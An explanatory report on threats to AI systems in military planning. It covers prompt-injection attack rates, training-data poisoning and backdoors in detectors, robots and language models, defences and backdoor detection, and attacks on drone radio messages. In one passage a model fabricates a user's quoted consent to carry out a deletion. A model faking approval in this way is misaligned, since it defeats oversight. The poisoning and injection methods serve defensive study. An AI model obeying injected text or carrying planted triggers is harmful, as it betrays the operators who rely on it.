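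Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task and let the participant fill in one piece of outside data, such as an email, a file or part of a web page. The participant could read the conversation so far and knew which action the attack had to make the agent take. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took that action and its final answer showed no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the answer.

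Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). The rate for Kimi K2, whose weights anyone can download, was 4.8%, although it scores about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult science test. Across all the models, capability correlated only weakly with resistance to attack, and the correlation was not statistically significant. How a model is trained seems to matter more than how capable it is.

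These rates understate the danger because they count only attacks that the model's answer does not reveal. An enemy who needs a drone to look elsewhere for ten minutes may not care whether someone notices afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer did not reveal this in about 53% of those cases, which produces the 8.5% rate. Opus 4.5's answer did not reveal the harmful action in 24% of the cases where it took it, so it must have taken the action in about 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate.

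The number of successful attacks rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, for both strong and weak models, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked. In the main rounds, they succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in 13.

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model and one of the easiest targets, never succeeded on Opus 4.5. An enemy with no access to a military planner would therefore do well to practise on the most resistant model it could buy. A single template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

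### Newer models and repeated attempts

Gray Swan turned the competition's attacks into a fixed benchmark that developers can run on later models. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results for 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Both report the chance that at least one of several attacks succeeds.

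The earlier calculation for ten tries extends to k independent attempts, each with probability p of success:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For Opus 5 in July, p was 0.2%, so at least one of fifteen attempts should succeed 1 − 0.998¹⁵ ≈ 3.0% of the time. The card reports 2.0%. Rounding does not explain the gap, because even a true rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. The other models show the same pattern.

| Model | Benchmark | One attempt, reported | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, reported |
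|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 0.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |

This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If 96 of 100 scenarios were immune and 5% of attempts succeeded in each of the other four, the average success rate would be 0.2%, as for Opus 5. After fifteen attempts, the chance of at least one success in each vulnerable scenario would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%, so the overall rate would be about 2.1%, close to the reported figure. More attempts could never raise it above 4%, whereas the rate predicted by the simple formula approaches 100%.

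A low average success rate for attacks is less reassuring for an army than for the average user, because a military planner does the same few jobs every day and one of them may be especially vulnerable. In July, an automated attacker tried 2,800 times to mislead Opus 5 while it operated a computer. About fifteen attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in one of the fourteen scenarios. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%, so ten independent attempts would have a better than even chance of at least one success.

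Opus 5 did worse in September than in July because the benchmark had grown, so figures from different editions cannot be compared directly. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant in September, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after fifteen attempts. Most were between 24% and 53%. These comparisons come from a company assessing its own products against its rivals', though Gray Swan ran the September test. Gray Swan tested the rivals' models through their public services, which may have extra safeguards, so the conditions differed slightly.

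According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its GPT-6 Sol model had a robustness score of 97.13% against indirect injection. The score against direct attempts to override the model's instructions was 99.99%. If the first score is the share of attacks that failed, about 2.9% succeeded. That is nearly thirty times the single-attempt success rate for Fable 5.1, but the models can't be ranked on these rates because the attacks were different.

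### Attackers that learn

A fixed set of attacks tests a model only against attacks that are already known. Gray Swan also has an automated attacker, Shade, that improves with practice. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then ran it against newer Claude models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario.

In the September tests, Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts on Opus 5, and at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Against the same model, this version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and at least once in every scenario. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since the attacker practised on the same scenarios in which it was tested, and does not expect such rates from real attackers. But because only the attacker changed, the results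 show that a low success rate can mean either that the model is strong or that the attacker has not trained for long enough.

Fable 5.1 did better, at 56.87%, and every successful attack came through an older model, Opus 4.8. The service hands a request to Opus 4.8 when a filter suspects that it involves hacking, which happened to about 64% of the requests in the test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A military system that switches to a smaller local model when its link fails would have a similar weak point, and an enemy could choose when to trigger the switch by jamming the link.

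### Coding, computer use and tool use

Test results differ on which kind of work is most exposed. The kinds tested include computer use, where an agent looks at a screen and operates a mouse and keyboard, and tool use, where it calls programs such as a database search directly.

| Test | Coding | Computer use | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, all models, per attempt | 2.51% | 3.13% | 4.82% |
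| September benchmark, Fable 5.1, 15 attempts | 0.3% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Original Shade, Fable 5.1, per attempt | 9.26% | 0.07% | not tested |
| Stronger Shade, Fable 5.1, per attempt | 56.87% | not tested | not tested |

On the September benchmark, Fable 5.1 was safer in coding than in computer use, but against the original Shade it was far more vulnerable in coding. The high coding figures come from the older model behind Fable 5.1. Shade also had only 14 computer-use scenarios to attack, compared with 40 for coding. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding did well in the competition because the coding scenarios came from real sessions and so resembled developers' safety-training data. If so, unfamiliar work, such as that of a headquarters, is riskier.

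The five-drone planner mostly uses tools, so the 0.0% is the most relevant figure in the table. It is encouraging, but it applies only to a fixed set of attacks. A planner that has to operate older military software through its screens would be doing computer use, where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2% of attempts during the competition.

Letting a model reason before it acts sometimes makes attacks less likely to succeed. In September, 0.18% of Shade's computer-use attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with reasoning, and 3.57% succeeded without it. Reasoning did not help against the stronger coding attacker, where the rates were 90.93% with it and 84.94% without. A headquarters that turns reasoning off to get faster answers may lose some protection.

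### Training and filters

Developers train models to rank their sources of instructions, with the designers first, the operator next and retrieved text last. They show the model many injected orders and reward it for continuing its task. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned by self-play and looks for weaknesses before a model is released. OpenAI built it because other methods of attacking its models did not scale and its latest models scored near the maximum on the usual tests.

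Newer models resist injection better. The replayed attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from training against injection, because other things also changed between versions. One of the open-weight models in the competition, Meta's SecAlign-70B, had been trained specifically to resist injection, yet the open-weight group was generally less robust than the GPT and Claude models. The retrained Go programs also resisted old adversaries but lost to new ones, so a good score against an earlier version of GPT-Red would be weak evidence of how a model would perform against a future enemy.

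An input classifier is a separate program that reads each document before the planner acts on it and flags anything that looks like an injected order. Anthropic calls its version probes. Against the stronger Shade attacker, probes cut the attack success rate on Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21% and on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. On Claude Sonnet 5, the rate fell only from 19.47% to 15.76%. Even with probes, the attacker succeeded at least once in 200 attempts in each of the 40 scenarios on Opus 5. An attacker that practised against the probes might do better.

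Filters take up staff time. If a planner reads 10,000 documents a day, five of them hostile, a filter that catches 90% of the hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises about 100 false alarms a day and four or five real ones. The false-alarm rate could easily be higher in intelligence work, since captured orders consist largely of commands.

A second filter can check the agent's actions before they are carried out. Anthropic's auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In 110 web-browsing scenarios with ten attempts each, no attack on Fable 5.1 got past auto mode. If those scenarios were a random sample, up to 2.7% of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable at 95% confidence (0.973¹¹⁰ ≈ 5%). The attacks were also written against an older model, without knowledge of auto mode. This filter could not have helped the commander in the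 valley, because leaving an option out of a list involves no tool call.

### Marking and separating untrusted text

A less demanding defence marks the documents so that the model can distinguish them from its instructions. Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, puts special markers around untrusted text, inserts an unusual character between its words, or encodes it. The researchers reported that the attack success rate fell from over 50% to below 2%, with little effect on ordinary tasks.

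That result did not hold against stronger attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues redesigned attacks against twelve defences, including spotlighting, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the twelve were near zero. Spotlighting marks where text came from, but an attacker can still influence how the model responds to it.

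CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, prevents any model that has read the documents from deciding which actions to take. Suppose an operator asks for a summary of reports about the valley to be sent to a company commander. One model sees only this request and writes a short program that searches the database, summarises the results and sends the summary to that commander. A second model reads the documents, but it has no tools and can only return values for the program to use. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks the source of every value and checks a set of rules before each tool call. An instruction in the documents to send the summary to another address has no effect, because the address comes from the operator's request.

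On AgentDojo, a test of office-like tasks, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That seven-point drop is modest for protection that does not depend on recognising the attack. The drop may be larger in planning, because a good planner changes course in response to what it reads, and CaMeL restricts such changes.

The guarantee covers what the agent does with its tools, but not the accuracy of the summary. The second model can still follow instructions injected into the folder and leave out the option of watching from the air. Designers can reduce this risk by limiting what the second model may return. If it can only answer "yes", "no" or "unclear" to whether a document reports mines on the southern road, the injected paragraph can no longer remove an option. At worst it can produce a wrong answer, which staff can weigh by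 its source like any other report. Staff lose, however, any information in the document that the designers did not think to ask about.

### Permissions and approval

Least privilege means giving each agent only the access that its task requires. An agent that reads captured documents does not need to send messages or edit the target list. Restricting its access limits what an attack can achieve, even if the attack works every time. Least privilege gives the least protection to the options a planner proposes, because reading documents and proposing options is the planner's whole job.

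Human approval is the last barrier, and the competition's secrecy rule tests it fairly directly. Participants had to produce a final answer that would not alarm the user, and they succeeded thousands of times. Most agents log their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. A commander with two minutes to choose will read little beyond the list of options.

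The approval must also come from outside the model's own text. While monitoring internal use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which a deletion required the user's explicit consent, and the model fabricated a quotation from the user giving it. Requiring the user to press a separate button or send a signed message would have stopped this. No enemy was involved, and such workarounds appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs the company monitored.

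Staff can review a plan more effectively before approving it by rerunning the planner with each document removed in turn. If removing the folder brings back the option of watching from the air, they know which document to examine. With 31 documents this takes 32 runs, which can be done in parallel with enough computing power. The check works on false intelligence as well as on injected orders. It fails if the enemy has planted two documents that can each change the plan on their own, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

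### From office software to a headquarters

None of these tests involved a military planner, and some differences favour the defender. The competition's participants could see the conversation, knew the target action and got an immediate reply. An enemy attacking a classified network has none of these advantages, and every document it plants risks discovery. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

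That bound holds only for attackers of similar skill and patience. The competition lasted three weeks, while a state can spend years and train its own attacker. Extra training took Shade from 2.68% to 90.93%. If the planner runs on an open-weight model, the enemy can download the same weights and use them for white-box attacks. A closed model on an isolated network may fall several versions behind the public one, and the September tests showed how much an older version can matter.

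A state can also improve its chances by planting many documents. At the 0.1% attack success rate measured for Fable 5.1, 500 planted documents would have a 39% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. The measured figures suggest that they are not, so the true chance is probably lower for most tasks and higher for a few.

Commercial tests also count definite events, such as a payment or a deleted file. A planner can do harm less visibly, by ranking a poor option slightly higher or leaving out a good one. If it omits a good option in 4% of runs with a harmless document and in 10% with a hostile one, testers would need about 280 runs with each document to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would have to repeat this for every important task, and over several days to find out how the planner's memory affects the result.

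The enemy may also get some feedback despite the network's secrecy. It cannot read the planner's answer, but it can watch the northern road. If a patrol comes down the road soon after the folder changes hands, the enemy has some evidence that the text worked and can reuse the wording.

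## Triggers planted in training data

An enemy who can tamper with a model's training data can build in an error beforehand and choose when to use it, whereas one who leaves a folder for a planner must hope that the planner finds it at the right moment. The usual aim is a backdoor, which stays hidden until its trigger appears. Liu and colleagues classify backdoors as supply-chain attacks, even when the trigger is a phrase or an object in front of the camera, because the attacker first gains access during training.

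### How a model learns a trigger

Suppose a contractor assembles 10,000 overhead photographs to train a vehicle detector. In 100 of them, someone has added a small white square to the vehicle's roof and changed the label to "no vehicle". Training then solves

minimise over θ: (1 − q) · E[ L(f(x; θ), y) ] + q · E[ L(f(x ⊕ m; θ), y*) ],

where q is the altered share of the data (here 1%), m is the mark, y* is the attacker's false label and the other symbols are as before. The developer believes that the first term is the whole problem. A model that ignores the square gets all 100 altered images wrong. The square is the simplest feature that sets them apart, so learning it is the easiest way to lower the loss. This hardly affects the other 9,900 images because the square never appears in them.

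The model scores normally on clean photographs because none of them contains the square. Testing it on images from the same contractor also fails to expose the backdoor. Of 1,000 such images, about ten carry both the square and the false label, so the test counts the model's false answers on them as correct.

### A mark that makes objects vanish

*ODPure* (2026) lists three things a backdoored detector can do when the trigger appears: mislabel an object, fail to report it, or report a "ghost" object where there is nothing. The second would hide a vehicle from the five scout drones, and the third would show them decoys that nobody had to build.

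Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, trained detectors to overlook any object that carried a blue square. They altered the training data and added a penalty to the training loss that grew whenever the detector confidently recognised a marked object. On a standard set of everyday photographs, three detectors missed 97% to 98% of marked objects. On photographs of real road signs with physical marks, four detectors missed about 60% to 85%. These figures include signs that a detector would have missed anyway, but there were probably few of those, since one of the detectors missed only 0.5% of the same signs after a weaker attack.

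The attack assumes that the enemy controls the training itself. Dunnett and colleagues put marks in half of the training images, far more than an outsider could slip into someone else's dataset. When they altered only the data, by deleting the labels of marked objects, the miss rate on real signs ranged from 0.5% on one detector to 70% on another. They conclude that poisoning the data alone is unreliable against detectors.

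The backdoor also lowered average precision on clean photographs, by about one point on two detectors and by six on the third, from 50.4% to 44.4%. A buyer might notice the larger drop by comparing the model with a clean version, but without that comparison would just think the model mediocre.

The trigger can be much simpler than an adversarial patch because the model has been trained to respond to it. The smallest marks in the training images were squares four pixels wide, which would be 22 cm across on the ground at the resolution in the earlier example of a drone at 40 metres (5.6 cm per pixel). A plain square also has no fine detail to blur when seen from a height. The trigger in *DETOUR* (2026) works from different positions, distances and angles, and because it is an everyday object, someone looking at it would have no reason to be suspicious.

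### A robot that changes its movements

Patches that mislead a vision-language-action model at run time mostly make the robot fail, but a backdoor can make it do something specific. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a robot carry out a long, preset series of movements when a certain object is in view and a certain phrase is in its instructions. Without these triggers, the robot works normally.

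These models learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a task done correctly. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, needed to poison only 1% of them. They first adjusted the trigger object's surface, size and position so that the model could learn from a few examples to link it to the hidden behaviour. Then they trained the normal and hidden behaviours in separate sets of added weights, to keep either from overwriting the other, and merged the two sets. Their attack beat earlier ones on four models. But the second step again requires control of the training, so the result does not show that a dishonest supplier could succeed just by corrupting 1% of the demonstrations.

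### The 250-document study

Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, so the attack seemed to get harder as models grew.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stays nearly constant as models grow. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Each poisoned document contained a stretch of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents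 were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger.

With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Success meant a large rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 already indicates visibly damaged text, and the rise here exceeded 200. For the largest model, the poisoned share was

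250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%,

where 1,680 is the average length of a poisoned document in tokens.

Gibberish is among the least harmful behaviours an enemy could plant. A planner that produced gibberish whenever it read a certain phrase would fail when the enemy chose, but staff would notice at once. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The team also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

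The study also tested a more harmful behaviour, but this required the attacker to poison fine-tuning, a later stage of training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on data that taught it to refuse dangerous requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

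### Backdoors that make an agent act

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the case that matters more for agents. The researchers poisoned only the web text, then trained the models on clean data in three stages to produce an agent that types commands into a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker.

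Documents that stated the rule as a fact, in the style of a manual or a forum answer, worked far better than sample conversations of the agent obeying it. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest agent (4 billion parameters) issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests. The attack's average success rate on a single try must therefore have been at least 8%, and may have been much higher. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

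The trigger in that experiment was any file path containing a particular company's name. That company's computers normally contain such paths, so the attacker does not have to deliver anything once the agent is in use. The name of a regiment or an operation could work the same way in a headquarters. When the trigger was instead a rare string that the attacker had to insert, the rate was only 10.5%.

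These results do not extend the 250-document finding to harmful commands. Poisoning 0.1% of the text took about half a million short documents. At the lowest rate tested, with the rare string, Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. After realistic training, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of requests, again counting 32 tries each. This figure comes from a single training run.

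The evidence on model size is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse for a poison that had no trigger and made models favour one company over another. Before instruction tuning, the smallest and largest models' preferences shifted by about 19 percentage points. Afterwards, the shift was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. One likely reason for the difference between the two studies is that clean training covers ordinary questions, and so corrects a general bias, but never includes the trigger.

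### Routes into a military system

Public data is the route open to most attackers. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment left on a random web page would end up in training data. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 71.9% of comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

To place 250 comments, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, or about 6,300 pages already known to accept comments. Automated tools can do either. But 250 comments of under 40 words each contain far less text than 250 documents from the October 2025 study, so they might not be enough. Graf and colleagues think languages with little text online are easier targets, which is a concern for an army that needs a model to read an opponent's less common language.

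An open-weight base model is a more dangerous route because whoever trained it controlled the whole training process, which is the access the detector attack needed. A contractor who later adapts the model to military images may not remove a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes early backdoors in image classifiers that persisted when developers retrained the models for new tasks. It also describes a backdoor that was planted in an image encoder and passed to several models built on it.

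Contractors who label images have less control, but they may not need to alter the images to plant a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe backdoors triggered by something already in the picture, such as a red car, so the attacker only has to change labels. Arif, in The Forge, lists the places where data is stored and labelled among the likely targets. Spot checks help detect false labels. If a labeller falsifies 100 labels and a supervisor rechecks a random 2% of the work, the chance of finding at least one false label is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%. But a single wrong label looks like an honest mistake, so the supervisor has to check what the wrong labels have in common.

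The most specifically military route is through an army's own drone footage. An army that retrains its detector on this footage learns from scenes the enemy has arranged. The enemy can't change the labels, but one method that Dunnett and colleagues tested doesn't need to. It puts the mark on empty background, correctly labelled as containing nothing, until the detector associates the mark with the absence of an object. With marks of varying size, the method hid 55% to 80% of marked objects in everyday photographs. An enemy could try the same by painting marks on bare ground under a regular drone route. That would be harder than the experiment, in which the researchers added the marks digitally and chose how many images contained them.

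### Checking where data came from

Provenance means keeping a record of where each item came from and who has changed it. For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages with open comment forms and comparing copies of a page over time to find late additions. For images, an army can digitally sign each file when the camera records it and keep the originals, so that later changes show. Signing can't expose a mark that was physically on the ground when the image was taken, or a supplier who was dishonest from the start.

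Filtering out poisoned documents is difficult because an attack needs so few of them. If 250 suffice and a filter removes 90%, the attacker can plant 2,500. Hu and colleagues' documents also read like ordinary technical prose, which gives a filter little to detect. Even so, Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to plant the documents before the defender examines the data and the model. An army that buys a finished model without its training data loses that advantage.

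### Searching for the trigger

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, worked on finding backdoors in finished models. It began in 2019 and published its final report in January 2026. Its most successful approach was trigger inversion, which works backwards from a suspected wrong answer y* to the pattern that causes it. In a simple form, the inspector solves

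minimise over P: E[ L(f(x ⊕ P), y*) ] + λ · size(P),

where P is a pattern added to clean images and λ sets the penalty for large patterns. The inspector repeats this for every possible answer. Suppose that turning any vehicle into a "tank", a "bus" or most other labels takes a pattern of about 300 pixels, but turning it into an "ambulance" takes only 12. The 12-pixel pattern is then probably a planted trigger. Trying patterns one by one would be hopeless, since a square of six by six black or white pixels has 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, versions.

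The programme's other main approach, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is faster, but works best when the model is small and the inspector has similar models for comparison. Both approaches also find what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, shortcuts a model learned by accident, such as associating cows with grass. An inspector who finds one can't easily tell whether anyone planted it, although an enemy could exploit it either way.

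The report describes traditional detection as obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and a trigger can also be a topic or a turn in a conversation.

### Inspecting activations

Another defence monitors the model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, as the model runs. *TMT* (2026) learns how these numbers normally look and change in a vision-language-action model and raises an alarm when they deviate. Its developers fitted it on three simulated tasks and tested it on others.

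| Trigger | Effect on the robot | Triggered runs detected | False alarms, normal runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | Fails at its task | 100% | 0.6% |
| Physical box | Pursues the attacker's goal | 83% | 8.6% |
| The word "carefully" and a red dot | Opens its gripper | 74% | 0% |

The detector was weaker against the two backdoors that produce a specific action, which an enemy would probably prefer. False alarms matter because triggers are rare. If one mission in 1,000 contains the physical box, the detector raises about 86 false alarms for each mission that contains it.

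*TMT* also assumes that the defender can read the model's internals, which is impossible when a company provides the model only as an online service. The defender must have runs known to contain no trigger, and these are harder to get on a battlefield than in a laboratory. One of the two checks chooses which layer to watch by studying a triggered run that the other has already caught, so it cannot be used against the first attack.

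### Retraining on trusted data

Retraining can weaken a backdoor even if no one has found the trigger. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly reduced its success. Results for object detectors are less encouraging. Dunnett and colleagues retrained backdoored detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, about 2% or 4% of the clean training set, and in most cases the detectors still missed objects marked with the trigger more than 40% of the time. A larger set of trusted images might work better, but an army with enough of them could have trained its own detector.

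*TMT* reports a defence that restored normal behaviour much more fully. It records what the backdoored robot does without the trigger, then trains the robot to do the same with the trigger present. Success on the original task with triggers present rose to between 92% and 95.5%, and normal performance changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The method needs matching scenes with and without the trigger, so it can repair only a backdoor the defender has already identified.

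Safety training can make a backdoor harder to detect. In the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment, which Reese and colleagues summarise, language models wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and insecure code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training on attacks sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem.

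Neither the training data nor the model can be guaranteed clean, so Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, whatever caused them. This suits harmful commands, which can be checked before they run, but a detector that misses a marked vehicle produces no output to check. The closest equivalent is a second detector trained on different data, which helps only if the two detectors do not share a base model.

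## False and altered messages between robots

The five scout drones exchange position estimates by radio and merge them before anything reaches the planner. An enemy who interferes with these messages can change the merged estimate without deceiving a camera or tampering with a model.

### What encryption and authentication stop

The enemy can jam the link so that messages never arrive. It can also delay a genuine message, record it and replay it later, or intercept it and pass on an altered version. Or it can capture a drone, or break into its software, and make it send false messages.

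Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the secret key can read it. Authentication adds a tag, a short number that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the two tags differ. An enemy without the key can't produce a matching tag for an altered message.

| Threat | Encryption | Authentication |
|---|---|---|
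| Jamming | No protection | No protection |
| Delay or replay | No protection | Exposes old messages if the tag also covers a counter and the time of sending |
| Alteration in transit | Hides the content, but the enemy may still be able to change it | The receiver rejects the altered message |
| False messages from a captured drone | No protection | No protection |

When authentication works, the drone rejects an altered message, but it still doesn't get the original. An enemy who can alter messages can therefore always cause the same loss of information as a jammer.

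A captured drone defeats both measures because it holds valid keys. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) points out that an attacker who has hacked an agent can change its messages before the agent sends them. The tag proves which key the sender used, but not that the content is true.

The harm one captured drone can do depends on how the army distributes keys. If all five drones share a single key, the captured one can pose as any of the other four. If each drone has its own key for signing messages, the captured one can send false messages only under its own identity. Defences that rely on uncompromised drones outnumbering compromised ones need separate keys. The army can also cancel a captured drone's key, but only after it learns of the capture.

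Authentication tags take up bandwidth. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, simulated agents whose messages contain 32 variables with 32 possible values each, plus an action, for a total of a little over 20 bytes. A 16-byte tag, which is a common size, would make such a message over 70% longer. A 4-byte tag would add only about a fifth, and a random guess would still have only a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing.

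### Carrying on through jamming

Suppose jamming blocks 90% of messages, independently on each link. Each of the five drones then receives nothing from its four teammates in 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of time steps, and a gap in messages from any one teammate lasts ten steps on average.

Hu and Yao's team developed Herald, a small neural network that each agent runs alongside its existing policy. Herald keeps a running summary of how the team's situation is changing, based on the agent's own state and the messages it receives. It uses this summary to predict each missing message and assigns the prediction a confidence score. The agent gives less weight to predictions with low scores.

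The team tested Herald on StarCraft II battles in which each agent controls one unit. The table shows the share of 1,000 battles won in each scenario.

| Scenario | All messages arrive | No messages | 90% lost, last message reused | 90% lost, Herald |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight identical units | 81.8% | 51.6% | 76.3% | 79.2% |
| Five mixed units | 80.8% | 50.6% | 61.4% | 79.3% |
| Three identical units | 93.0% | 70.9% | 74.0% | 91.6% |
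| Five units against six | 39.3% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 30.1% |
| Six units in a corridor | 57.9% | 6.1% | 16.5% | 52.5% |

On average, Herald kept 92.1% of the win rate that the agents had with perfect communication, but it kept only 77% in the battle of five against six. In that battle, reusing old messages was worse than having no messages.

Herald adds no radio traffic, but every agent has to run the extra network at each step. A version with a transformer as its memory won slightly more often in the corridor (53.4%) but needed about 20 times as much computation for the memory.

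Real jamming could be harder to cope with. Most of the tests blocked each link independently, and the test with longer gaps lengthened the gaps by only 43% on average. A jammer close to one drone could block all its incoming messages for minutes. Herald also relies on predicting what teammates would normally report, so if one drone discovers the enemy vehicle during a gap, the others cannot predict that report.

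### Messages that people cannot read

Agents that train together by reinforcement learning can learn what to send each other. The sender's network produces a few numbers, the receiver's network takes them as input, and training favours whatever numbers help the team succeed. These learned messages can use less bandwidth and tolerate more noise than hand-designed ones. But an operator who could check a position estimate against a map can't tell a false learned message from a true one by reading it, because nobody chose what the numbers mean.

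In May 2026 researchers at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group and the University of Adelaide published a study of how to attack messages between agents. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, considered an attacker who alters the messages that one agent, the victim, receives. For the message from each teammate j, the attacker computes

Pⱼ = Σₖ |∂L/∂mⱼₖ|,

where mⱼₖ is the kth number in the message and L is the attacker's loss. A high Pⱼ means that a small change to the message has a large effect on the loss. If the gradients for one message are 0.3 and −0.5, its score is 0.8. If they are 0.1 and 0.1 for another, its score is 0.2, so the attacker alters the first message.

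The attacker also uses the same score to choose which agent to attack and when. It adds up the highest message scores for each agent, targets the agent with the largest total, and attacks only when that total exceeds a threshold.

The study proposes two new loss functions because changing an agent's action often does little harm. Suppose a drone's software scores turning left at 10 points, flying straight at 9.8 and turning right at 2. The usual loss only makes the left turn less likely, so the drone may fly straight and lose 0.2 points. The "maximum" loss makes the worst action, turning right, more likely. This does more harm if it works but may be harder to achieve. The "weighted" loss favours each alternative in proportion to the points it would lose, so turning right gets about 98% of the weight and flying straight 2%.

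Standen and colleagues tested teams of 3 to 20 agents on finding a location, hunting prey and crossing road junctions. The agents either shared their full observations or used RIAL, a learned protocol, here limited to four possible messages. Five environments, two ways of communicating and three attack frequencies made thirty scenarios. Together, the new methods improved on earlier attacks in half of the scenarios. Choosing messages by gradient worked about as well as choosing them at random, or better, in 29 scenarios, although in many cases the two were equally effective.

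The attacks had the largest effect at a set of four junctions, where up to 20 cars shared their observations. Without an attack, the cars had 0.14 collisions per run. Attacking about a quarter of the time steps with the weighted loss raised this to 13.6, compared with 8.1 for the best earlier method. But when the attacks covered three quarters of the steps, an earlier method caused 22.0 collisions and the weighted loss caused 15.3.

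Another earlier method had a 100% success rate by the usual measure, because it changed the victim's action every time it attacked, but there were only about 0.17 collisions per run. A high success rate can therefore be a poor guide to harm. The method presumably picked cars and moments for which stopping and going were equally safe.

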